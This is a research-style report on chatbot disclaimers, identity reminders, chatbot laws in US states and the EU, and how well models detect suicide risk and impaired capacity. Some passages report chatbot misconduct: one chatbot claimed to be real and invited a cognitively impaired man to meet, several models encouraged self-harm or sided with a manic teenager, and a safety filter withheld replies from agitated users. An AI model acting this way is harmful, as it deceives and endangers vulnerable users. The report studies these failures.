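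Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people about 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89 per cent across exchanges with a disclaimer and from about 41 to 88 per cent across those without one. The disclaimers may not have caused these differences, because the exchanges also varied in symptoms, tone and accuracy. In the exchange with the highest figure, the chatbot wrote that "Heartburn is never dangerous" and then added a disclaimer. Most participants thought the advice was wrong, which would be reason enough to want a second opinion even without the disclaimer.

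More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people were better at catching an AI's errors in three kinds of task after reading a description of where it tended to fail. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred advice to double-check or verify the results. People may not follow the advice they prefer, but specific advice at least gives them something to do. For Leila, a specific warning might be "I don't know what happened the last time you stopped, so ask a pharmacist before you skip a dose."

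### Could identity reminders do harm?

Introducing a chatbot as human can affect people even when they suspect it is a chatbot. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

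This suggests that a reminder could make people less open even if it tells them nothing new. That might protect their privacy, but it could also keep them from mentioning that they feel suicidal. The study is weak evidence because it had only 22 participants, who had short conversations about everyday topics. The results were also mixed, since participants rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it.

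Evidence is mixed on whether an AI label makes support less comforting. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a response less satisfying and less empathic when it carried an AI label. By contrast, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found only limited evidence of such a bias in two experiments in which 1,141 people rated written relationship advice. Interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) felt understood by chatbots but did not believe the chatbots cared. A single label probably reduces comfort only slightly for most people, but none of this research tested repeated reminders during a crisis.

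The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may fail or do harm. Their February 2026 paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is an opinion piece, not a trial. They wrote it in response to laws that require regular reminders.

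They point out that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know that chatbots are not human. Many confide in a chatbot for that reason, expecting it not to judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder might deepen the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent. It might also hurt users who get comfort from a chatbot but feel sad that it is artificial, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox". A lonely person may feel lonelier after a reminder that their only confidant is a machine.

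Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a few users might try to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to do so. In Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), Campos-Castillo describes two teenagers who died and had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to other realities. She acknowledges that interest in that community may have led to risky chatbot use, or that stress and mental health problems may have caused both. These cases do not show that a reminder prompted anyone's death.

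The first part of the argument is the most convincing, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support it. The claim that reminders increase attachment is weaker. If users already know that a chatbot is not human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. Bringing the fact to mind could still affect them, but it might just as well weaken the attachment. Warren-Smith and colleagues' results suggest it might, since people wrote less to the chatbot introduced as a chatbot. This objection does not apply to the warning about loneliness, because a reminder of a painful fact can hurt even people who already know it.

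Supporters of reminders can point to the minority of users who do not know they are talking to an AI, or who lose sight of it. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, mentions a cognitively impaired man who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. Surveys of healthy adults provide little information about people like him. But the chatbot's claim to be real would have contradicted any notice, so preventing it from making that claim would probably have protected him better.

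Indirect evidence also suggests that how people see a chatbot matters. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to Replika over three weeks. Seeing it as humanlike helped explain how much the conversations affected their relationships with other people. Reminders might reduce those effects if they made a chatbot seem less human, but the researchers did not test this.

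People have a right to know what they are talking to, even if a reminder changes nothing. That right is a strong reason to tell every user clearly at the start and to answer truthfully whenever someone asks, but a much weaker reason to interrupt a person who already knows. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less harmful in less emotional conversations, and want research on when to pause them.

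### People in acute distress

No published trial seems to have tested a disclaimer, or a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, on people in acute distress. The evidence on notices comes from students, online volunteers and other people who were mostly calm, many of them responding to imaginary situations.

The closest trial tested a different kind of message. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an anonymous online test for suicidal thoughts. Most people who take it have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10 per cent go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 test-takers who had severe suicidal thoughts and little interest in making contact. All had the chance to say what was holding them back. A randomly chosen half then read a message about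 that barrier, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The others read the helpline's general advice.

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1 per cent of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7 per cent of those given the general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had read the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They may have meant it, but the helpline was anonymous, so it was impossible to check whether they followed through. The tailored message raised stated intentions without raising immediate clicks, which is a reason for caution about the intentions students reported in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

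At the end of the trial, everyone had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline". About a third of the people who finished in both groups clicked "helpline", although the researchers had recruited only people with little interest in contacting it. An easy next step may matter more than the wording above it, but the trial can't establish this, because everyone had the same buttons and the volunteers may have been more open to help than other visitors.

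The result also complicates a recommendation by Nepal and colleagues that chatbots ask what keeps people from seeking help. In their audit, only 2 per cent of the replies that urged outside help asked this. Asking seems sensible, although a fixed message about the barrier did not lead more people to click in the Dutch trial. A chatbot could discuss the barrier at greater length, but whether that would work better is unknown. Tone may matter too. In the ranking by Varadarajan and colleagues, a reply that acknowledged the person before showing crisis resources came first, ahead of one that showed them immediately.

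There is little other research on messages to suicidal people online, and most of it concerns whether people respond. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes only three on such messages, one of which is the Dutch trial. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) measured how people engaged with a helpline advertisement triggered by crisis-related searches. A click shows that someone noticed the advertisement and acted on it, but a user can understand a disclaimer without clicking anything.

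The Dutch trial does show that researchers can ethically compare messages among people with severe suicidal thoughts while keeping the helpline one click away for everyone. A chatbot company could compare two disclaimers the same way, then ask users one question, such as what the chatbot could do if they were in danger tonight.

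## What does the law require chatbots to tell people in distress?

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which are broadly AI systems that can maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations. All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

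Some of these laws may not cover the general-purpose chatbots that many distressed people use. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A chatbot that someone first used for help with spreadsheets fits California's definition more easily than Oregon's.

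### Who gets a reminder, and how often

New York has the simplest rule. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), every user of an AI companion must get a notice that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. State Assembly member Alex Bores defended the reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* as a way to interrupt a growing emotional attachment.

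The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. If a woman sees it at breakfast, then returns in distress at eight in the evening and types until half past ten, the company may not have to show it again, even though this is when she most needs to know what she is relying on. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law also does not define when one interaction ends and the next begins, so it is unclear whether a half-hour break restarts the three hours.

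California requires a notice that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. The three-hour reminder, which also suggests taking a break, is only for users the company knows are minors. A July 2025 version of the bill would have given everyone the reminder, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators narrowed the requirement before the bill passed.

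The table compares four of the laws as enacted. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| State | First notice to adults | Repeated for adults | Repeated for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, once a day at most | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | No | Every three hours |
| Oregon | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | No | Every three hours |
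| Washington | At the start | Every three hours | Every hour |

In California and Oregon, a company might not have to tell an adult that its chatbot is an AI. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew without a label that they were talking to an AI, and a company could use results like that to argue that no reasonable person would be misled. The reasonable-person standard is sensible for most users, but it doesn't protect a man in a psychotic episode who comes to believe that someone is typing the replies.

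Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from generating anything that contradicts the notice that it is not human. The rule protects minors and adults, including people like the cognitively impaired man who set out to meet a chatbot.

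An earlier draft from the Washington State Legislature included a notice that the chatbot should not be used for mental or physical medical advice, but legislators dropped the notice. None of the four laws in the table requires a company to warn an adult that the chatbot makes mistakes.

In September 2026 California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which rewrites the state's rules for minors. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes the three-hour reminder and requires a notice in language suited to a child, "reinforced periodically during extended interactions" but at no fixed interval. By default it also limits minors to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the act gives no date for removing the old reminder, so under California's usual rule the removal takes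 effect on 1 January 2027. For the six months in between, the state would apparently have no law requiring repeated reminders for anyone.

### When a user expresses suicidal thoughts

New York's crisis rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer the user to a service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis line. California has a similar requirement for users of all ages, and companies there must also publish their crisis protocol. From July 2027 they must report each year how many referrals they issued, though that figure won't show whether anyone understood the referral or called the number.

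Most of these requirements are about the first mention of suicide, but Oregon's law also covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after getting the 988 details. The company must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" in these cases. Nepal and colleagues simulated this situation in their audit.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly did not specify what the additional intervention should be. It could be a question about what is stopping the user from calling, or an offer to connect them to a person. A company could also write a second, longer message and have a psychologist approve it. Anyone injured because of a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so judges may eventually have to decide what counts as an additional intervention. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation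 procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Adam's Law goes further for minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is less strict. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company must notify the parent (if the accounts are linked), give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both.

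Companies must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified. California requires no equivalent notice for adults, who would have to find the company's published protocol on its website. Joshua Enneking, who allegedly asked ChatGPT what would trigger a human review, was 26, so the notice for children would not have covered him.

### Laws about AI therapy

At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three in 2025. Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed, according to Tobey and colleagues.

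Nevada's AB 406 prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care. Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act is the strictest of the three. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars them from leaving therapeutic decisions to AI.

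The Illinois act also comes closest of these laws to requiring medical consent. A therapist who wants to use AI on a recorded or transcribed session must tell the patient in writing what the AI is for and get specific consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count. But the rule protects people who have a human therapist. Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot instead may have accepted the kind of terms that the act treats as inadequate.

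Laws that restrict claims about chatbots can fail to cover cases where users treat a chatbot as a therapist even though the company never described it as one. Colorado's companion law extends beyond mental health and restricts claims to be a health care provider, dietitian or attorney. The state's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape how the state enforces the law.

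### The European rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This requirement does not apply if that would be obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The article does not require later reminders or a protocol for suicidal users.

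A person in acute distress may be none of those three things. The act's preamble does ask companies to consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is also meant for them. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. A severe mental illness might count as a disability, but a night of distress after a divorce almost certainly would not.

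### How this differs from medical consent

English law presumes that people have the capacity to decide, and under *Canterbury* an American doctor fulfils the duty to disclose by making a reasonable effort to convey the information, even if the patient does not fully grasp it. Medical law doesn't guarantee understanding either, so it would be unfair to criticise chatbot laws just because they don't.

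The two bodies of law differ more in what must be disclosed. A surgeon has to disclose risks and alternatives. The general rule for chatbots requires disclosing only that the product is an AI and, after a user has expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, one alternative, a crisis line.

California and Oregon's test for a notice, like the first half of the *Montgomery* test, depends on what a reasonable person would think. Neither state adopted anything like the second half, which concerns the particular patient. The UK Supreme Court also held in *Montgomery* that doctors should talk to patients in a way that helps them understand, and that routinely collecting a signature is not enough. None of the four companion laws in the table requires a company to check an adult's understanding.

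Adam's Law comes closest to requiring that users understand the disclosures, though only for minors. Its disclosures must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By 2028, companies must also test their interfaces on representative groups of children and parents. The tests cover whether people can find and use the safety features, so a company could pass without learning whether any particular child knows what the chatbot cannot do. None of these laws requires a comparable test for adults.

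None of the rules requires anyone to assess a user's capacity. A doctor who has reason to doubt a patient's capacity must look into it, but under the companion chatbot laws of New York, California, Oregon and Washington, a company that notices signs of mania doesn't have to act on them unless the user also expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

The crisis referral and Oregon's additional intervention depend on the user's state, but the identity notice does not. Both *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* allow a doctor to withhold information in the rare cases where disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. New York and Washington have no such exception for reminders, so a company there could not lawfully follow Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's suggestion to pause them during a crisis, even if research showed that pausing was safer. It could choose gentler wording, since neither state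 prescribes a script.

California legislators have considered a rule triggered by the user's condition. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a bill on "crisis interruption pauses" that had reached a Senate committee by August 2026.

### Age as a substitute for vulnerability

When these laws protect some users more than others, they usually do so by age. In Washington, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing outputs designed to isolate a minor from family or friends. This rule may help Nadia if she is 17 when the chatbot persuades her that her sister is tired of her, but it does not apply if she is 30. Adam's Law similarly prohibits a chatbot from claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship between them. That rule might have helped Leila, who is 29, if it covered adults.

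New York's newest law, S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These include flattery, emotional appeals and outputs suggesting that the AI is human, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The law's definition is not limited to products marketed as companions (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*).

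The ban also covers users whose age the company has not checked, so it protects a lonely 40-year-old woman from a flattering chatbot until she proves her age. Companies in California can likewise avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Distressed adults may therefore benefit from these laws, but only because the company does not know they are adults.

Age is a reasonable criterion, partly because a date of birth is much easier to establish than a state of mind. The Washington State Legislature also found that minors face a greater risk of emotional dependency and of having harmful thoughts reinforced. The law presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and a two-hour daily limit on every upset adult would conflict with that presumption. But many of the protections, such as barring a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of the user, restrict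 the company and would not take any decision away from an adult.

Adults can still turn to ordinary consumer protection law. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Those claims could establish duties that the companion laws leave out, though a lawsuit comes after the harm.

### Should everyone get the same notice?

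A uniform notice takes little work, because a company can write it once. It is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can open the app and check whether the reminder appears after three hours. A rule that depended on distress would be harder to enforce, because the investigator would have to establish how the user was feeling, whether the company should have known, and what it should have displayed in response.

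Privacy is the strongest argument for uniform rules. Even age rules create a conflict between identifying minors and collecting less data about them, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatting About Chatbots* (2026) raises this as a question for companies. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would in effect force companies to check every user's age. A duty to judge users' mental state would be far more intrusive, and people might hide their distress if they knew a company was scoring it.

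The privacy objection is weaker than it looks because all twelve companion laws already require companies to detect suicidal expressions. A company that detects one could then tell the user, without collecting more data, whether a human will read the conversation. The objection is much stronger against a system that tries to infer psychosis or incapacity from ordinary messages.

Legislators could also make a uniform rule more informative by keeping New York's fixed timing and requiring one more sentence that states whether anyone is watching the conversation and whether anyone will come to help. An investigator could check this just as easily. A suicidal adult would learn something that may change what she does next, and the company would not have to guess how she felt.

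## Can a chatbot tell when a user's capacity is impaired?

The companion chatbot laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts, and many models can now recognise them. Neither the laws nor the models address capacity. A system built to find suicidal users would miss a man who gives away his savings during a manic episode and flag many people who can decide for themselves.

### Distress, suicide risk and capacity

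Distress is about how someone feels, suicide risk is about what they might do, and capacity is about how they make a particular decision. The invented messages in the table show how distress, suicide risk and impaired capacity can occur separately.

| Message | Distress | Suicide risk | Doubt about capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He left this morning and I can't stop crying." | Clear | No sign | None |
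| "I've felt so calm since I decided. My sister's taking the dog." | Not obvious | Serious | Possible |
| "Haven't slept since Sunday, feel amazing, giving it all away tonight." | None | No sign | Strong |

The woman in the second row may still be able to decide whether to let her sister come over. Her message is worrying partly because she is calm, so a system that looked for upset language could miss it.

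*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models. One model returned no reply in 34.2 per cent of conversations where the user's state was escalating, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide. Its safety filter apparently reacted to agitation more than to danger.

### What a chat log leaves out

In a MacCAT-T interview, the patient answers questions about a defined decision just after hearing a standard set of facts about it, so a wrong answer is informative. The interviewer also asks for reasons, follows up vague answers and watches the patient throughout.

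A chat log may not include a decision, an explanation of its risks, or a request to compare the options. Someone can write about her marriage for an hour without deciding anything. If she never mentions the risks of stopping her tablets, perhaps she can't grasp them, or perhaps nobody told her. She may also not compare her options because nobody asked her to.

Of these gaps, a chatbot's inability to see the user is the easiest to measure. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, which were given transcripts of three psychiatric interviews with an actor, with 108 mostly junior clinicians, who watched the videos. Both groups judged whether each of 100 signs and symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. GPT-5.1 agreed with an expert panel on 72 per cent of them, compared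 with an average of 68 per cent for the clinicians.

Nine of the signs, such as restlessness and blunted emotional expression, depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these "not assessable" 63 per cent of the time, while the clinicians' most common answer was never "not assessable". For a chatbot reading a transcript, "not assessable" is a reasonable answer, and better than inferring someone's demeanour from punctuation.

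But the transcripts came from full psychiatric interviews, so someone had already asked the right questions. Psychiatrists can also judge capacity fairly reliably from typed MacCAT-T transcripts, especially with a short summary of the patient's history. A chatbot's failure to ask these questions is therefore probably a bigger problem than its inability to see the user, and it could at least ask some of them.

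Clinicians often skip capacity assessments too. *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* (Hyndman, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 243 of 696 admissions to two London psychiatric wards (34.9 per cent) had a capacity assessment on record. The rate was 53 per cent on the intensive care ward and 10 per cent on the ordinary acute ward. Only 6 of the 96 admissions mainly for mood disorders had a recorded assessment.

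Staff may have assessed some patients without recording it, and because the law presumes capacity, not every patient needs an assessment. Still, 82 per cent of these admissions involved detention under the Mental Health Act, so doubts about capacity can't have been rare. Real patients often don't get an ideal interview, so it would be unfair to compare a chatbot only with that standard. But patients on a ward have staff nearby who may notice later that something is wrong.

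### How well models recognise a crisis

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on messages from public mental health datasets. Four experts first sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". They agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.55). When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.65). A high score for detecting crises is hard to interpret when experts disagree this much about what counts as one.

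The researchers then collected five models' responses to about 2,000 messages. The table shows the share of responses with the worst possible score, which covers encouraging self-harm or providing unsafe information.

| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm without intent to die |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 4.8% |
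| Grok 4 Fast | 6.4% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o mini scored all the responses, including its own, and its scores were within one point of the human raters' on a five-point scale 84 per cent of the time. The differences between models are large enough that some scoring error would not eliminate them. But each model was given one message with no earlier conversation, and *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, notes that most studies in this area rely on single exchanges written by researchers.

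In longer conversations, chatbots may notice signs of risk but fail to ask about the user's safety. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. They faulted the chatbot for missing signs of risk in only 1.5 per cent of ratings, but for not asking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 53.3 per cent. They found the simulated users' writing only somewhat realistic, so the exact rates may not apply to real people. The pattern still suggests that chatbots would struggle to judge capacity, which depends even more on asking questions.

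Newer models do better, though unevenly. *K-Bench* (2026), a clinically calibrated test from September, found that the leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore risk. In Rein and colleagues' test, from October, the median model met 82.5 per cent of the clinicians' criteria for recognising a crisis. Yet in 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met all of those criteria, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. Most of those replies were still of some use, and only 5.5 per cent of a sample offered no route to human help anywhere in the conversation.

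Chatbots have more trouble grading suicide risk than noticing it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025, concluded that general-purpose chatbots systematically misjudged intermediate levels of risk.

A detector can also run separately from the chatbot. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied Sona, a mental health chatbot. A classifier built on Claude Opus 4.7 checks Sona's conversations after they end. In expert-labelled dialogues, it identified all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 without them. These results are excellent, but the test was easier than real life because the comparison group left out dialogues with weaker warning signs.

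### Tests that come closer to capacity

To judge capacity, a chatbot would have to notice when illness is driving a decision. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), a psychiatrist posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support the teenagers' plans. One was a 16-year-old boy who had stopped his medication and had not been sleeping for weeks. He said that his parents and psychiatrist thought he was manic, and that God had commanded him to leave school and start a street mission.

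Four of the ten chatbots supported the boy leaving school, but none supported his wish to try cocaine. All ten reacted to the obviously dangerous topic, while some failed to connect an ordinary-sounding decision with the symptoms he had just described. This is only indirect evidence about capacity, because Clark pressed the chatbots to take a position, and a chatbot could have recognised the mania and agreed with the boy anyway.

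Language models have judged legal capacity directly in at least one study. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) used 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital board of three specialists. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read a summary of each case and the relevant law, then chose full guardianship, one of three other measures, or no guardianship.

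The models' agreement with the board ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.73. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board in 86.3 per cent of cases, while a system that recommended full guardianship every time would have matched it in 65.8 per cent. The models did worst on cases of guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness, which Turkish law grants only to people who request it. They got only about 30 per cent of these cases right and mostly recommended full guardianship instead.

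The summaries left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, so the models lacked a legally decisive fact. Even so, they erred towards taking control away, which is the error that capacity law is designed above all to prevent.

In this study, specialists had also done the hardest part of the work by examining each person, and the models were given the results. A summary might report that a woman had trouble following the interview and had impaired judgement. Nearly half the people had dementia, and the question was whether they could manage their affairs in general. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can tell from an ordinary chat if a distressed person can make one particular decision.

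### Why most flags could be wrong

OpenAI's warning about testing for rare conditions applies to individual flags too. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If it also has 99 per cent specificity, it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12 per cent of its 11,335 flags are correct.

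The detector's accuracy is made up for illustration, and the 0.15 per cent is OpenAI's estimate, which came from automated detection. Using the Sona classifier's test results instead would raise the share of correct flags to about 19 per cent. But 309 dialogues are too few to measure such a small error rate well. Given the margin of error, the classifier's specificity could be between 97.7 and 99.8 per cent, which would put the share of correct flags between 6 and 43 per cent.

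The result also depends heavily on who uses the service. In the second phase of the Sona study, which recruited people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, a fifth of participants reported recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. If a fifth of a chatbot's users really were at risk, about 96 per cent of the illustrative detector's flags would be correct. A specialist service could therefore act on flags that a general-purpose chatbot should treat as weak evidence.

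Even a correct flag is weak evidence that a user lacks capacity. In Owen's London study, 31 of the 45 inpatients who had recently attempted suicide or seriously injured themselves had capacity to make the main decision about their treatment. The proportion may be quite different among chatbot users, but if it were the same, 930 of the 1,350 correctly flagged people would have capacity and 420 would not. Fewer than 4 per cent of all the flags would then mark someone who was both at risk and unable to make that kind of treatment decision.

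Better risk detection would not solve this. On the same assumption, a perfect detector would flag all 1,500 people at risk, and about 1,030 of them would have capacity. It also would not flag manic users who expressed no suicidal thoughts, although among the London patients, those with mania were the most likely to lack capacity.

### What a false alarm costs

If a flag only prompts the chatbot to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary question. The scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues used classifies such questions as less than ideal but unlikely to do harm. The user's answer also provides new evidence, so a company can accept many false alarms at this stage and still take drastic action on very few of them. The section on adaptive disclosure covers what the chatbot should say next.

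In the second phase of the Sona study, 172 of 650 participants set off at least one alert, either through a questionnaire or in conversation, and clinicians reached 73 of them by phone. The clinicians completed 71 assessments, some of them repeats. In 30, they found no suicidal thoughts or past attempts. In 40, they found past suicidal thoughts or attempts but no current suicidal thoughts, and in one they found current suicidal thoughts.

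The assessments do not establish that 30 of the 71 alerts were false, because people may tell a stranger on the phone less than they told an app. Fifty of the assessments followed questionnaires and 21 followed conversations, and Glasner and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately.

The one person with current suicidal thoughts described concrete plans by text message but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the person's emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, which police carried out. The person denied any suicidal intent, and nobody took them to hospital. The visit may have helped, or the sight of the police may have prompted the denial. The same visit could frighten someone whom a detector had flagged by mistake, and it would not benefit them.

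Even if nobody calls the police, a chatbot that wrongly treats a woman as unable to decide may harm her by withholding information she needs or by no longer taking her reasons seriously. With 9,985 false flags per million users, a company should want much better evidence before letting its chatbot do either.

### Does reading someone's mental state need consent?

People don't ask permission before noticing that a friend sounds low, and a chatbot that ignored a user's tone would give worse answers. Consent matters more once a company turns the chatbot's reading of a user's mood into a label, stores it or shows it to someone, because a man who opened a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet has not asked for a psychiatric opinion.

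Asking for consent during a crisis is circular because the person's ability to give it may be in doubt. An alternative is to ask at sign-up, when most people are calmer. Sona's participants learned before the screening that a member of the clinical team might contact them over safety concerns. Yet several of the seven people Glasner and colleagues interviewed were surprised to hear from someone, including some who remembered the notice. One said, "I didn't think you guys would actually do it".

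They had understood the notice but had not believed it applied to them, much as Leila knew that AIs make mistakes but thought hers would protect her. One participant wanted a separate page at sign-up saying "we might call you if we think it's necessary". Another was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller. The interviewees mostly appreciated the contact, but they were a small group who had agreed to talk about it, and people who resented it may have been less willing to be interviewed.

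The companion laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts, so a user who does not consent to this can only stop using the product.

No such duty covers guesses about psychosis, mania or incapacity, so the case for seeking separate consent is stronger there. Such guesses are easy to make (GPT-5.4 identified simulated users' mental health conditions from a single conversation), and if the company kept a wrong one, the user could find it hard to get it corrected. But the people most likely to need this monitoring may refuse it because of their illness. Someone with bipolar disorder could agree to it while well, by asking the chatbot to tell him when his messages suggest that he has stopped sleeping.

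## What would disclosure that adapts to the user's state look like?

Adaptive disclosure varies the content, length and timing of information according to the user's situation and state. If Leila asked about stopping her antidepressant, an adaptive chatbot would tell her more when she was calm than in a suicidal crisis. It would not have to judge her capacity, which chatbots cannot yet do reliably. Most published designs respond to the subject of the conversation, which is easier to recognise.

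### Consent that depends on what the user types

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, propose four tiers of consent for chatbots that give health advice. The system sorts each message into a tier by how sensitive it is, and the tier determines what the chatbot asks and what the company may store. The user agrees to this sorting at sign-up, but that agreement alone does not let the company keep sensitive messages.

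| What the user types | What the chatbot asks | What happens if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | Nothing new | The company keeps the messages for a limited time, which the user can change |
| Mental health disclosures outside a crisis | Whether the company may keep them, in a short notice the user can put off | The conversation continues and the company does not routinely store it |
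| Signs of a crisis | Nothing | The chatbot offers crisis help at once, and the company keeps the messages only as long as safety reviews or the law require |
| A personal history that builds up over many conversations | Explicit permission, which the user must renew periodically | The company deletes it automatically |

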